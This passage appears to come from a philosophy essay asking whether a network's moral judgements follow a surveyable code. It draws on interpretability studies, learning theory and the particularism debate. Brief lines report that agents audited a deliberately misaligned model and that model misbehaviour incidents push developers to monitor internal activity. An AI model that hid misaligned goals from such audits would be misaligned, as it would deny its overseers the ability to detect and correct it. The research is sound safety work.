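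Training on human judgements is unlikely to produce anything like Policy D, partly because Policy D is pseudorandom, which means that no efficient program can tell its verdicts from coin tosses. An efficient training program that learned Policy D from examples well enough to predict unseen verdicts noticeably better than chance could be used to tell the two apart. So if pseudorandom functions exist, no efficient training program can learn them from examples, and a network that judges new cases well did not learn to do so from pseudorandom labels.

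The definition does not rule out a network that agrees with people on most cases and behaves pseudorandomly on the rest. Someone could build one deliberately, because a large enough network can carry out any cipher. Ordinary training probably never produces one. Gradient descent changes the weights in small steps that reduce the error, but a cipher with a nearly correct key predicts no better than chance, so small steps toward the right key would not reduce the error. This argument is plausible but not a proof.

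Weaker obstacles may matter too. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* points out that some functions may look random only to observers with a particular limit on computation, such as a running time that grows with the square of the input's length. It says such functions are likely relevant to machine learning, even if they are less important for cryptography. A moral network could follow a rule that would take ten times more computing to find than the investigator has available.

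All these limits apply to observers who see only inputs and outputs. A network that computes Policy D must represent the key somehow in its weights. Someone who examines the weights may be able to recover the key, much as Nanda and colleagues found the procedure a network used for modular addition.

### Planted rules in transformers

Planted-rule tests require networks whose rules are known in advance. A tool called Tracr builds such networks by compiling short programs into the weights of a transformer. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, point out that these transformers differ from trained ones because most of their weights are zero and no two features share units. A method that succeeds on them may therefore fail on a trained network.

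Gupta and colleagues therefore built a more realistic set of 86 transformers, trained to follow known programs. One program handles sentences that mention two people and then repeat one of the names. It finds the repeated name, suppresses it and predicts the other. During training, the researchers took an internal value, such as the position of the repeated name, from the run on one sentence and copied it into the run on another. They did this in both the program and the network, and adjusted the network until its answer changed in the same way as the program's.

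An earlier form of this training allowed a network to answer every question correctly and pass every copying test while units outside the planted program still influenced its answers. Gupta and colleagues addressed this by also copying values into those units and penalizing any change in the answer. They trained their 16 main networks until each passed both kinds of test on 100 percent of validation cases. Without this precaution, a recovery rate could be misleading, because a method that correctly described what the network did would count as having missed the planted rule.

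They then compared five methods for finding the parts of a network that carry out the program. ACDC clearly beat node subnetwork probing (p ≈ 0.0004), although an earlier comparison on ordinary networks had been much less clear. A version of edge attribution patching did about as well as ACDC, but the standard version did poorly. A failure by the standard version would be weak evidence that there was nothing to find.

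A ranking does not give the recovery rate required for the Bayesian calculation. These methods also only locate the parts of a network that perform its task, and someone still has to write down the rule. Each of the networks performs one small task, so even an exact recovery rate for them would probably be too high for a network that judges moral cases described in prose.

Tests on large language models plant a disposition instead of a program. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe a second copy's internal activity in words, and a third to reconstruct the activity from the description. They gave this tool to AI agents investigating a model that its developers had deliberately misaligned. These agents did better than agents with other tools,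 and could succeed without seeing the misaligned model's training data. Researchers have also planted principles in data about people's preferences to test whether a method called Inverse Constitutional AI recovers them.

The calculation also needs a false-alarm rate. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn that several popular interpretability methods can produce plausible explanations of networks whose weights are still random. The title refers to a similar false alarm in a 2009 experiment, in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it did not correct for the number of comparisons it made.

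Suppose a method reports a compact rule for 90 percent of the networks that have one and 50 percent of those that do not. If the initial probability that a rule exists is 50 percent, a failure lowers it to 17 percent, and a success raises it only to 64 percent. With no false alarms, meaning reports of a rule where none exists, a failure would lower it to 9 percent. A method that reported rules equally often in both groups would provide no evidence. False alarms are much less of a problem for short rule lists in a language that investigators chose beforehand. Investigators could measure the false alarm rate by running the method on networks trained to memorise verdicts assigned by coin toss. These make better controls than networks with random weights, which might happen to follow a simple rule.

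### Training a network to be readable

Two networks can perform equally well even when one is much easier to describe. In a 2018 method called tree regularisation, Mike Wu and colleagues penalised a network during training according to the average number of questions a decision tree needed to imitate it. The resulting networks were about as accurate as ordinary ones, but much smaller trees could imitate them. In 2025, OpenAI researchers trained transformers in which nearly all the weights were zero, so each unit connected to only a few others. On simple tasks, the circuits they found in these models were much smaller than those in ordinary transformers that predicted text about equally well.

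Design changes made for other reasons can have a similar effect. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata returns to InceptionV1, an image-recognition network whose last layer once seemed almost impossible to interpret. Cammarata applied design changes that engineers have since adopted to help the later layers of deep networks learn, and kept the network's size and training data the same. With these changes, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret.

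When extraction fails, an investigator could train a second network on the same moral cases, this time for readability. If it reached the same accuracy and yielded a compact rule, a long code would not be needed to judge those cases that well. The first network might still follow no compact rule, because two networks that are each 90 percent accurate can disagree on up to 20 percent of cases, so the investigator would need to measure how often the new rule matches the first network's judgments.

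### Difficulty with large models

Attempts to understand large language models are the most extensive search of this kind so far, and they have not fully described any model. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks by breaking them into interpretable components. This has proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on safety work that can produce benefits within about 18 months. A year earlier, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* had announced that Google DeepMind's team was making a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering.

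Lindsey's reasons for the change are partly practical. Models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so developers need to monitor the models' internal activity now. Several incidents of misbehaviour also require investigation. A team might make the same choice even if a complete account were achievable in ten years, so the decision is weaker evidence about networks than the earlier difficulty is.

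We would expect difficulty extracting a rule whether the rule is enormously long, the methods are weak, or there is no rule at all. Because this difficulty is about equally likely under each explanation, it barely changes their relative odds.

Recent work on individual neurons gives some support to the idea that earlier methods were weak. By the most generous measure in a 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI, about 1.7 percent of a language model's neurons were interpretable. In a newer essay, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 percent of the neurons in Qwen3-32B, a newer model, have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activity separately. The two figures come from different models and measures, and Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. The work is also disputed, and The Information covered it under the title *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research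 that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*. A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), also finds that neurons are predictable and can be described concisely.

The choice of method can make a neuron look disorderly. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in a Llama model that is active for a question about the password-cracking software John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron makes the model more likely to say "John", but judged only by what activates it, it seems to respond to two unrelated topics. When Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons contribute to the output, they found two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

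Finding readable neurons does not show that a compact rule exists. If each of a million neurons had a one-line description, the full description would take a million lines, plus an explanation of how the neurons interact. These findings make it more plausible that large networks contain some intelligible structure, but a description of that structure could still be far too long for anyone to survey.

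A complete account of a language model would be long even if the model's moral verdicts followed five rules, because it would also have to cover everything else the model can do, such as recalling geography, using the grammar of dozens of languages and writing software. To learn whether the moral verdicts follow a compact rule, an investigator would have to extract rules for those verdicts alone, using a method with a known recovery rate on planted rules of similar difficulty.

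## Can a network that judges new cases well have no rule at all?

When extraction fails, the network's accuracy on cases it did not train on is still useful evidence. A network that had only stored its training verdicts would have no basis for judging a new case. Some philosophers have reasoned the same way about people and concluded that morality must follow a pattern that someone could put into words.

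### The learnability argument

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith made this argument in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). They start with an example of how our verdicts depend on the facts. We hear that someone broke a promise and judge the act wrong. Then we learn that breaking the promise was necessary to save a life, and we judge it right. If we find out that breaking the promise cost many more lives, we judge it wrong again.

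Sukristiono (2025), in *Debunking Moral Generalism*, reconstructs the argument premise by premise. Slightly condensed, it runs:

1. Situations that are alike in every non-moral respect are alike morally.
2. So for every complete non-moral description of a right act, it is a necessary truth that any act fitting the description is right.
3. These truths either follow a pattern or are a random collection.
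4. Finite creatures like us can learn what "right" means from a limited number of examples and apply it correctly to new cases.
5. We could not do this if the collection were random.
6. So the truths follow a pattern.

Particularists can accept the first four steps but dispute the fifth. Jackson, Pettit and Smith add that the acts must have something in common besides being right, and that we must be able to describe it in non-moral terms.

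Wittgenstein's remarks on games suggest an objection. Tennis, chess and patience seem to have no single feature in common, only overlapping similarities. Jackson, Pettit and Smith answer that games could still share a disjunctive feature, such as having F<sub>1</sub> or F<sub>2</sub> or F<sub>3</sub>. Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, points out that this must mean more than being on a list of all the games, since nobody denies that games have that in common. A set of if–then rules differs from a table of verdicts in the same way, because the rules are a disjunction of features and the table is a disjunction of cases.

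Jackson, Pettit and Smith also consider the reply that the pattern exists but nobody can state it. They argue that we could not know what is right without knowing the pattern, and that knowing it requires having concepts for it, which lets us put at least part of it into words. This answer is less convincing for a network, which may be able to use a pattern without having concepts or words for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a different doubt. The argument may ultimately depend on the view that moral words have purely naturalistic definitions, which hardly anyone drawn to particularism would grant.

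### Dancy's reply

Dancy replies in *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?*. He accepts the plausible starting point of the charge against him, that we acquire moral concepts from instances, but denies that the instances must therefore be similar in a way that only a generalist can accept. He suggests neural networks as an example of how such learning might work. A network does follow rules, such as the equation that determines each unit's activity and the procedure that adjusts the weights, but Guarini notes that these are not moral rules.

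Dancy also drew on the psychologist Eleanor Rosch, who held that we learn most concepts by picking up properties that typical members have but others may lack. Her subjects recognised robins as birds faster than they recognised penguins as birds. Tsu observes that the difference in speed is not explained by saying that people detect the same common feature in both birds.

Tsu gives further alternatives to the view that competence with a concept rests on a shared feature. John Horty holds that competence with "bird" includes the default that birds fly, which we drop when we learn that the bird is a penguin. Tsu also takes from McDowell the view that competence comes from sharing a way of life. In China, an elderly man who dances in colourful clothes for his aged parents is showing filial piety. A foreigner could see several such dances, notice what they have in common, and still not understand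 why they count as pious.

Jackson, Pettit and Smith find it incredible that we could apply one word consistently to acts with nothing in common. Tsu replies that people can follow a rule consistently even when the things it covers are not alike. Someone could apply Goodman's "grue" with perfect consistency, although it covers both green things and blue ones. A real example is "jade", which names two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, that differ in structure and chemical composition. Whether the two minerals count as similar depends on how we measure similarity, and Jackson, Pettit and Smith do not propose a measure.

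These replies weaken the case for a single shared feature, but some still leave a short code. "Jadeite or nephrite" is a rule with two clauses. "If it is a penguin, it does not fly; otherwise, if it is a bird, it flies" is an ordered rule list, which stays short if the exceptions are few. Rosch's account helps Dancy more, because it replaces shared features with closeness to typical examples.

*Rules* observes that chimpanzees, wolves and lions maintain a complex social order, which their young must learn, although they have no language to state rules in. So animals can learn a social order without stated rules, though the order may still follow a pattern. Väyrynen argues in *Shapelessness in Context* that the apparent lack of a non-moral pattern behind evaluative terms has general causes unrelated to evaluation. If so, it is not a sign that morality in particular resists codification.

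### Guarini's Moral Case Classifier

Guarini examined Dancy's suggestion by training a network, the Moral Case Classifier, on cases of killing and letting die. Each case involves two people, Jack and Jill, and one of two actions. There are six possible motives, such as revenge, and eight possible consequences, such as saving many innocent lives. The network has 8 input units, 24 hidden units and one output unit, which should return 1 for permissible acts and −1 for impermissible ones.

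The network receives a case one phrase at a time, first "Jill", then "kills", and so on. After each phrase, it copies the values of its hidden units to 24 context units, which feed them back in with the next phrase. This makes it a recurrent network and gives it a working memory. Guarini found that training went much better when the network had to judge each case as it unfolded instead of only at the end, and some networks could not learn the task any other way.

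He trained the network on 59 cases and tested it on 267 others. He then looked at cases about escaping an imposed burden, a topic from Judith Jarvis Thomson's defence of abortion, in which you wake up connected to a violinist who will die unless he can use your kidneys for nine months. The network judged it permissible to let someone die to escape such a burden but impermissible to kill for the same reason. This held for all 37 cases of each kind, 4 in the training set and 33 in the test set.

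One explanation is that killing counts against an act, escaping a burden counts in its favour, and killing outweighs it. Another is that "killing to escape a burden" counts against the act as a whole, and its parts contribute nothing separately. Guarini calls the second view ultra holism.

To decide between them, he first tested the parts on their own. The network had never trained on "Jack kills Jill" without a motive or consequence, but it classified the act as impermissible. When he replaced the action with a meaningless input and kept the escape from a burden, its output was "permissible".

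He then applied principal component analysis to the 24 hidden units. Their values place each case at a point in a 24-dimensional space, and the analysis finds the directions in which the points vary most. The first direction separated permissible from impermissible cases. In general, killing, revenge and the suffering of many innocents moved a case towards the impermissible end, while self-defence, escaping a burden and relieving extreme suffering moved it the other way. The fifth direction also reflected separate features. Permissible cases scored high on it if they involved escaping a burden or saving many innocent lives, and higher still if they involved both.

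Guarini also used Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how a group is spread out, to measure how far one case of killing to escape a burden was from the centre of each group. The network judged this case impermissible, but the case's hidden representation was closer to the permissible cases. His explanation is that escaping the burden outweighs killing in the hidden layer, while the weights leading to the output reverse the balance. Each feature pushes in the same direction at both stages, but with different strength. If the combination of killing and escaping a burden were an indivisible whole, there would be no obvious reason for it to resemble the permissible cases.

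Guarini uses the term "weak contributory standard" for a rule that specifies whether a feature counts for or against an act but not how strongly, and he defends such standards for people too. Suppose a man is stuck in the only exit from a cave, and the people inside can escape only by killing him. Morally, this is more like having to wound him gravely than like only having to ask him to try harder. He thinks this is because killing still counts against the act even when saving everyone else outweighs it.

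### How much a network of this size can show

Guarini calls his analysis preliminary and says that more complex systems may behave differently, because his network and its cases are simple. He also accepts that another distance measure could give different similarities. The network cannot link rape and enslavement as violations of autonomy unless their descriptions mention autonomy.

The consistent directions may also come from the labels. If the people labelling the cases always treated killing as a reason against an act, a network that learned their verdicts would probably do the same. We couldn't infer from that network what another would learn from people who counted the same feature for an act in some contexts and against it in others. Also, 59 training cases are few for a network that would have almost 800 weights in the usual version of this design.

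Guarini's results count against ultra holism as a description of this network. He also argues more generally against a weaker view, extreme holism, which says that features have a direction within each case but no default direction that carries over to other cases. Without defaults, he argues, we would have to store every verdict separately, so we would be "massive lookup tables" and could not judge a new case.

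The modular addition networks that Nanda and colleagues studied are a counterexample to this argument. In their task, the number 20 does not favour any answer by default, since it gives 7 when added to 100 and 21 when added to 1. Yet the networks learned to answer pairs they had never seen. A learner can therefore generalise without default directions if the features combine in a regular way. This helps Dancy only a little, because the regularity in those networks turned out to be a short procedure.

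### Rebuilding a classifier from a few cases

Learning theory, the mathematical study of learning from examples, gives a more general account of what a learner needs. In 1986, Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth described sample compression. One part of a compression scheme selects a few cases from a labelled sample, and the other uses only those cases to build a classifier that classifies the whole sample correctly.

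Suppose an act is wrong whenever it does more than some unknown amount of harm. From 10,000 judged acts, we can keep only the least harmful one that people judged wrong. The classifier "anything at least this harmful is wrong" reproduces all 10,000 verdicts.

Littlestone and Warmuth proved that compression guarantees generalisation. If k cases are enough to rebuild the verdicts on a random sample of n, then with probability at least 1 − δ the classifier's error rate on new cases from the same source is at most

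[ln(n choose k) + ln(1/δ)] ÷ (n − k).

This works because the n − k discarded cases serve as a test. The classifier got them all right without using them, and there are only "n choose k" ways to pick the cases it did use. With 10,000 cases and 95 percent confidence, the upper limit on its error rate is about 0.1 percent if it used one case and 5.7 percent if it used 100.

They also asked whether anything learnable can be compressed, and Shay Moran and Amir Yehudayoff proved in 2016 that it can. Their result concerns classes of possible policies. A class is learnable, in the standard sense, exactly when its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is finite. This dimension is the largest number of cases to which the policies in the class can assign verdicts in every possible combination. The class of all tables for our 20 features has a dimension of 1,048,576, because it contains every combination,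 including those produced by coin flips. Moran and Yehudayoff showed that when the dimension is finite, a fixed number of stored cases is enough, however large the sample. In their scheme, a learning program generalises separately from several small groups of stored cases, and the resulting classifiers vote.

The number of stored cases in the proof can grow exponentially with the dimension, so it may exceed a million at a dimension of 20. The theorem gives no useful limit for a real network with thousands of weights. It does show that a learnable class never requires a separate entry for every case in the sample.

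### Precedents in place of principles

A complete description of the classifier includes both the stored cases and the method for rebuilding it from them. In the example about harm, the method contains the principle, and the stored case only supplies the cut-off. Other methods contain much less moral content.

The simplest way to judge new cases without a rule is nearest-neighbour classification, which gives each new case the verdict of the most similar stored case. Thomas Cover and Peter Hart proved in 1967 that, as the number of stored cases grows, the method's error rate approaches at most twice the lowest rate any method could achieve. A judge who worked this way would decide by precedent, and could explain why an act was wrong only by pointing to a very similar earlier case.

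A network that judges a new case by copying the verdict on a similar stored case needs a measure of similarity under which similar cases usually get the same verdict. Suppose we store a random half of the 1,048,576 cases and measure similarity by the number of features two cases share. Almost every new case has a stored neighbour that differs from it in one feature. Under the majority policy, on which an act is wrong when at least 11 features are present, copying that neighbour's verdict gives the right answer about 82 percent of the time. Under the parity policy, copying always gives the wrong answer, because changing one feature always reverses the verdict.

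A generalist could say that the similarity measure contains the principles. A measure that gives killing more weight than coat colour does encode that killing matters more, but not that it counts against an act. Whether a feature counts for or against an act comes from the precedents, and it can differ from one group of precedents to another, as it does for illegality in Dancy's protest example. Guarini argues that anyone who applies similarities to a new case must be carrying over whether each feature counts for or against the act, but a nearest-neighbour classifier carries over only the verdict.

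A classifier like this still has a compact description. A thousand precedents, each with 20 features and a verdict, take 21,000 bits, 2 percent of the length of the full table. The precedents and the measure of similarity together determine the verdict in every possible case. But a precedent, like a row of the full table, does not show which features mattered, so it fails Väyrynen's test for a principle. Particularists could accept such a classifier as a model of moral judgement. Generalists could reply that a better description of the same verdicts might replace the thousand precedents with a few principles.

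### Why good learners memorise rare cases

A network might also combine a short code for common cases with precedents for rare ones. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2020), Vitaly Feldman explains why this can be the best way to learn. He measures how much a network has memorised a training case by how much more likely it is to get the case right when trained with it than without it.

Suppose half of all moral cases follow a short code that a network learns perfectly. The other half are spread evenly over 10,000 rare kinds, and knowing the verdict for one kind doesn't help predict the verdict for any other. In a training set of 20,000 cases, each rare kind will appear once on average. About 37 percent will not appear at all, 37 percent will appear exactly once, and 26 percent will appear more often. A network that remembers every kind it has seen and guesses about the rest will judge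 91 percent of new cases correctly. A network that also guesses about the kinds it has seen only once, treating them as possible mistakes, will judge 82 percent correctly.

In practice, a learner cannot tell whether an unusual training case is a labelling error or the only example of a rare kind. Memorising an error does little harm, because few future cases will resemble it, but ignoring a genuine example means guessing whenever that kind comes up again. When many kinds are rare, the wrong guesses add up.

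Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang tested the idea on image classifiers later in 2020. They trained thousands of networks, each on a random 70 percent of the images, and compared networks trained with a particular image to those trained without it. Removing the memorised images from the training data reduced accuracy on new images more than removing the same number at random. Some memorised images mainly helped with one or a few very similar test images, as a precedent would.

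Later research supports part of this account. Gavin Brown and colleagues proved in 2021 that for some tasks any accurate learner must retain almost all the information in many of its training examples, including irrelevant details. But Michal Lukasik and colleagues found in 2023 that distillation, which trains one network to imitate another, tends to reduce memorisation while improving accuracy on new images. So at least some of what ordinary networks memorise is unnecessary. None of these experiments used moral cases, and rare kinds may make up a larger or smaller share of moral cases than of photographs.

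If moral cases have a long tail, a network could judge new cases well and still have a long list of rules that nobody could shorten. In the example above, the verdicts on the rare kinds of case have no more pattern than coin tosses, so an exact code needs a separate clause for each kind. The network still judges new cases well because each clause covers many cases.

### What success on new cases rules out

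Good performance on the training cases is weak evidence that a network has learned a rule. In 2017, Zhang and colleagues assigned random labels to the training images of standard image classifiers, and the networks still learned to reproduce almost all of the labels. They could do no better than chance on new images. A network judging new cases under the coin-toss policy would also do no better than chance, so its probability of getting at least 900 out of 1,000 right would be less than 1 in 10<sup>160</sup>.

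If a network correctly judges 90 percent of 1,000 new cases, none of them near-copies of training cases, we can reject the idea that its verdicts are a bare list. In this weak sense, Jackson, Pettit and Smith are right that there must be a pattern. But the pattern could be a short code, thousands of separate clauses, a collection of precedents, or a procedure like the one for modular addition, which nobody would recognise from the cases alone.

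The result also applies only to cases like those in the test. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge argue that a wise person can judge reliably across a full range of new circumstances, and that this requires a complete set of exceptionless principles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objection that they exaggerate what wise people can do, since their skill might fail in entirely new circumstances. A network might fail in the same way, and a high score on familiar kinds of cases would not reveal it.

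A network that relies on precedents may become less accurate as test cases become less similar to anything in its training data. Such a decline is only suggestive, because a network that had learned a rule imperfectly might also do worse on unfamiliar cases. A more direct test is to remove one training case, retrain the network several times, and see which verdicts change. If only the verdicts on similar cases change, the network was probably using the removed case as a precedent.

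## When is a rule too long to count as a codification?

A network that judges new cases well might follow thousands of separate rules. Suppose an investigator extracts 10,000 if–then rules that together reproduce every verdict of the network. Each rule gives conditions under which an act is wrong, and an act that meets none of them is judged not wrong. At 50 rules to a page, the list fills 200 pages. This size is realistic, since Lal and Mithal's exact copy of a small income-predicting network took 12,802 rules. Whether the list is a codification depends on what a code is supposed to do.

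### True principles and usable standards

Guarini calls a claim or a list of conditions surveyable if someone can use it as a premise when reasoning about what to do. He applies this test to the conditions that accompany a single moral feature, such as killing. Some conditions switch the feature's contribution on or off, while others only make it stronger or weaker. For example, planning may make a killing worse when bank robbers decide in advance to shoot tellers who offer no resistance, but less bad in a just war of self-defence, because it stops the killing from getting out of hand.

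People can still reason from the standard that killing counts against an act when the conditions that affect how strongly it counts are too many to survey. But if the conditions that determine whether it counts at all are too many to survey, people can say only that killing sometimes counts against an act and sometimes does not. Guarini allows that a complete description of those conditions might still exist. There would then be a true principle about killing but no standard that anyone could reason from.

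The 10,000-rule list passes this test for the verdict "wrong" but fails it for "not wrong". A person can show that an act is wrong by citing one rule that applies, but to show that it is not wrong, they have to check that none of the 10,000 does. An ordered list would be harder still to use, because even the verdict "wrong" could depend on checking thousands of earlier rules.

### What philosophers ask of a principle

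McKeever and Ridge require less than Guarini does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, their argument from practical wisdom requires a finite number of features that can be reasons, and a finite number of conditions that enable or defeat them in regular ways. The wise person must grasp the resulting principles at least implicitly but need not use them as premises, just as people who reason well grasp the rule that "if P then Q" and "P" together give "Q" but rarely state it. On this view, a person could have a code of 10,000 rules without being able to recite any of them.

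Length alone does not put a list of 10,000 rules beyond human learning, since most adults know tens of thousands of words. If all the rules come up equally often and one example is enough to learn each, a person would need about 23,000 cases to encounter 90 percent of them, which would take 6 years at ten cases a day. Encountering all of them would take about 98,000 cases, or 27 years.

Väyrynen adds that a principle must be universal, meaning it makes no essential reference to particular people, times or places. Rules built from repeatable features easily meet this requirement, even when they are so narrow that they apply to only one case. But a rule that narrow does not show what different cases have in common, and Väyrynen finds it hard to say how general an explanatory principle must be. A guide, by contrast, is valuable if it helps conscientious people act well more reliably, and it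 may leave room for judgement.

Thériault (2020), in *Particularism and Generalism Revisited*, asks whether principles can codify all or most of morality in "finite and manageable terms", and argues that they cannot. This is the strictest of these demands on length. The list fares as follows:

| Demand | Does the 10,000-rule list meet it? |
|---|---|
| Finite and without exceptions | Yes |
| Universal | Yes, if its features are repeatable |
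| Explanatory | Only if the rules contain no irrelevant conditions and are not too narrow |
| Open to implicit grasp | Perhaps, after years of experience |
| Usable as a premise | One rule at a time, but not as a whole |
| Manageable | No |

Thériault also defends a version of the uncodifiability thesis called principled particularism. If the list's verdicts were all correct, the list would refute principled particularism but not the claim about manageable terms.

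### How many rules people can follow

Computer scientists have tested how well people use rule sets, but only very short ones. For *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) recruited 900 people online and analysed the results of the 367 who passed a practice test and did not pause for too long. The participants read rules about which foods or medicines suited an imaginary alien, then predicted a recommendation, checked one, or judged whether a change in the alien's circumstances would make a difference.

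In one pair of experiments, people applied rule sets of 2, 5 or 10 lines. Each extra line added about one second to the time they took to answer correctly, though the effect was statistically significant in only one of the two settings. The number of lines had no significant effect on accuracy. At one second per line, a person would need almost three hours to apply 10,000 lines to a single case, but this estimate extrapolates far beyond ten lines and ignores boredom and mistakes.

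New concepts slowed people down more than extra lines did, with each concept adding about six seconds. People were also slower when the rules defined a concept and then used its name than when the rules spelled it out each time. Description length is therefore a risky measure of readability, since a definition that shortens the description may still slow the reader. But the rule sets in that experiment had only four lines besides any definitions and used each named concept twice. In a list of thousands of rules, where a concept might recur hundreds of times, learning its name would probably be worth the effort.

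The task also matters. People took 9 to 21 seconds longer to judge whether a change would alter the verdict than to make a simple prediction, and they made more mistakes. Explaining a verdict with a moral rule requires such judgments, so a list of rules might be short enough to apply but still too long to explain much.

In *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models* (2011), Huysmans and colleagues used credit-scoring problems to compare formats for presenting the same kind of information. According to Lage and colleagues, participants preferred decision tables and were more accurate with them. *Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021) adds that the experiment used seven levels of size and that people tended to take longer on more complex tasks. The advantage of tables suggests that the easiest format for looking things up may not be the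 one that best shows why a verdict holds.

None of these experiments found the length at which people can no longer cope. It is above ten lines for careful readers with the rules in front of them, and there is probably no sharp boundary. An investigator can still draw a provisional limit as a vertical line on a fidelity–complexity curve. On the curve for Policy B, the invented policy with a long tail, a limit of 10 rules allows 68 percent fidelity, 100 rules allow 90 percent, and 10,000 allow 99 percent. People could learn the first 10 or 100 rules as a guide even if the complete standard were far too long.

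### A person, a court or a machine

Courts work with statute books much longer than 200 pages. No judge knows all the law in force, but indexes and opposing lawyers point the judge to the relevant provisions, and each side has a motive to find exceptions the other left out. The judge can then reason from a few premises. Legislators help by grouping related provisions under headings. Rules that a program extracted from a network would have no headings, so someone would first have to sort them by topic.

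Someone who has found the right rule still has to decide which cases it covers. Väyrynen recalls H. L. A. Hart's example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park, where someone has to decide whether a Jeep placed there as a war memorial counts as a vehicle. A longer list of rules would raise more questions of this kind.

A group can also divide up the search. At one second per rule, 100 clerks with 100 rules each could check in under two minutes whether any of the 10,000 applies. But if they find nothing, the judge's premise is their testimony that no rule applies, and the full list is not a premise in anyone's reasoning.

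A computer could do the clerks' work in a fraction of a second. But if everything a person can do with a computer counted as surveying, the requirement that a code be surveyable would exclude almost nothing, because a person could run the network, and its weights would then count as a surveyable code too. The requirement still excludes some codes if the computer must return a reason that a person can check and use. With the 10,000-rule list, it can do this for the verdict "wrong" by displaying a rule that applies, so that a person can check that the conditions hold. It can't do this for the verdict "not wrong", because the person has to trust that the search didn't miss a rule.

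### The parallel with unsurveyable proofs

Mathematicians have argued about a similar problem since 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem. It states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Their proof reduced the problem to well over a thousand arrangements of regions. A computer spent more than 1,000 hours checking them, and nobody could read through that part of the argument.

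The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that accepting the four-color theorem changed what mathematicians meant by a proof. Proofs had been convincing, surveyable and formalizable, but no person could survey this one. Mathematicians believed the result partly because they trusted a computer, which Tymoczko considered a kind of experimental evidence. He compared them to a community that accepts theorems on the word of a brilliant mathematician whose arguments are too long for anyone else to follow.

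Paul Teller replied in 1980 that people need to survey a proof to know that it is one, but that surveying is not part of what makes it a proof. On this view, computers only gave mathematicians a new way of checking proofs. Defenders of a very long moral code could likewise say that the code would be the standard of right and wrong whether or not anyone could take it in, and that its length would affect only how people found out about it.

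The comparison fails in three places. The four-colour theorem has a long proof, but the theorem itself is short and anyone can understand what it states. In the moral case, the code itself is long, and someone who accepted it would not know most of what they were accepting.

A machine can also check whether a proof is correct, because each step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic. In 2005, Georges Gonthier completed a version of the four-colour proof that a general-purpose proof checker could verify. A program can similarly check whether a rule list matches a network, but no accepted procedure checks whether the verdicts are morally right.

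Finally, people have to apply a moral code afresh to each case, whereas mathematicians can use the theorem without rechecking its proof. Someone who learns from a reliable machine that an act is wrong may well know this. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that philosophers typically treat moral knowledge from testimony as derivative, and the debate about principles concerns the more basic knowledge that testimony passes on.

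### Short proofs about small networks

Recent work on neural networks connects proofs to rules by measuring how long a proof about a network has to be. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 small transformers to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and return the largest. Running a network on all 16,777,216 possible inputs proves its exact accuracy but takes a lot of computation. They looked for shorter proofs based on an understanding of how the networks work.

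They found that the networks pay much more attention to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. A proof can use this fact to skip most inputs, but it must assume the worst about anything the explanation leaves out. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies and compared the length of each calculation with the accuracy it guaranteed. Four of them show the trade-off:

| Method of proof | Arithmetic operations | Average accuracy guaranteed |
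|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2<sup>47</sup> (about 140 trillion) | 99.9% |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 2<sup>25</sup> (about 34 million) | 95.3% |
| Also treat all sufficiently small numbers together | 2<sup>21</sup> (about 2 million) | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of combining two quantities | 2<sup>21</sup> (about 2 million) | 34.9% |

In this task, the correct answer is always the largest number, so a network's accuracy is also the fidelity of the one-line rule "return the largest number". The rule has a fidelity of 99.9 percent, and anyone can survey it. But even the proof that guarantees only 70 percent takes about 2 million operations, which would take a person 24 days at one per second. A short rule can therefore describe a network almost perfectly even when the proof that it does so is too long for a person to survey.

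The shorter proofs guarantee less because the weights contain small irregularities with no known pattern. A proof that does not work out how the resulting errors combine must assume the worst case. For one part of the network, this made the assumed error orders of magnitude larger than the actual error. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, readable explanation of why such errors do not build up. They also found that when an explanation matched a network more closely, a proof of the same length guaranteed more.

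An investigator could instead test a short rule on a random sample, which takes much less work but can miss inputs on which the rule fails. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026) examines transformers built so that their computations can be read off as Python code. Some of the resulting programs answered every sampled test correctly, but a formal verifier found inputs on which they failed. A moral code could likewise match a network on every sampled case and still differ from it on a rare kind of case.

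Compact proofs can also help choose between explanations. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) studied networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. Earlier researchers had given two conflicting explanations of these networks, and neither alone yielded a useful guarantee of accuracy. Wu and colleagues used their own explanation to prove at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 percent of the networks, in a third of the time it takes to run every input. For the other networks, the explanation may be incomplete or the method of proof too crude.

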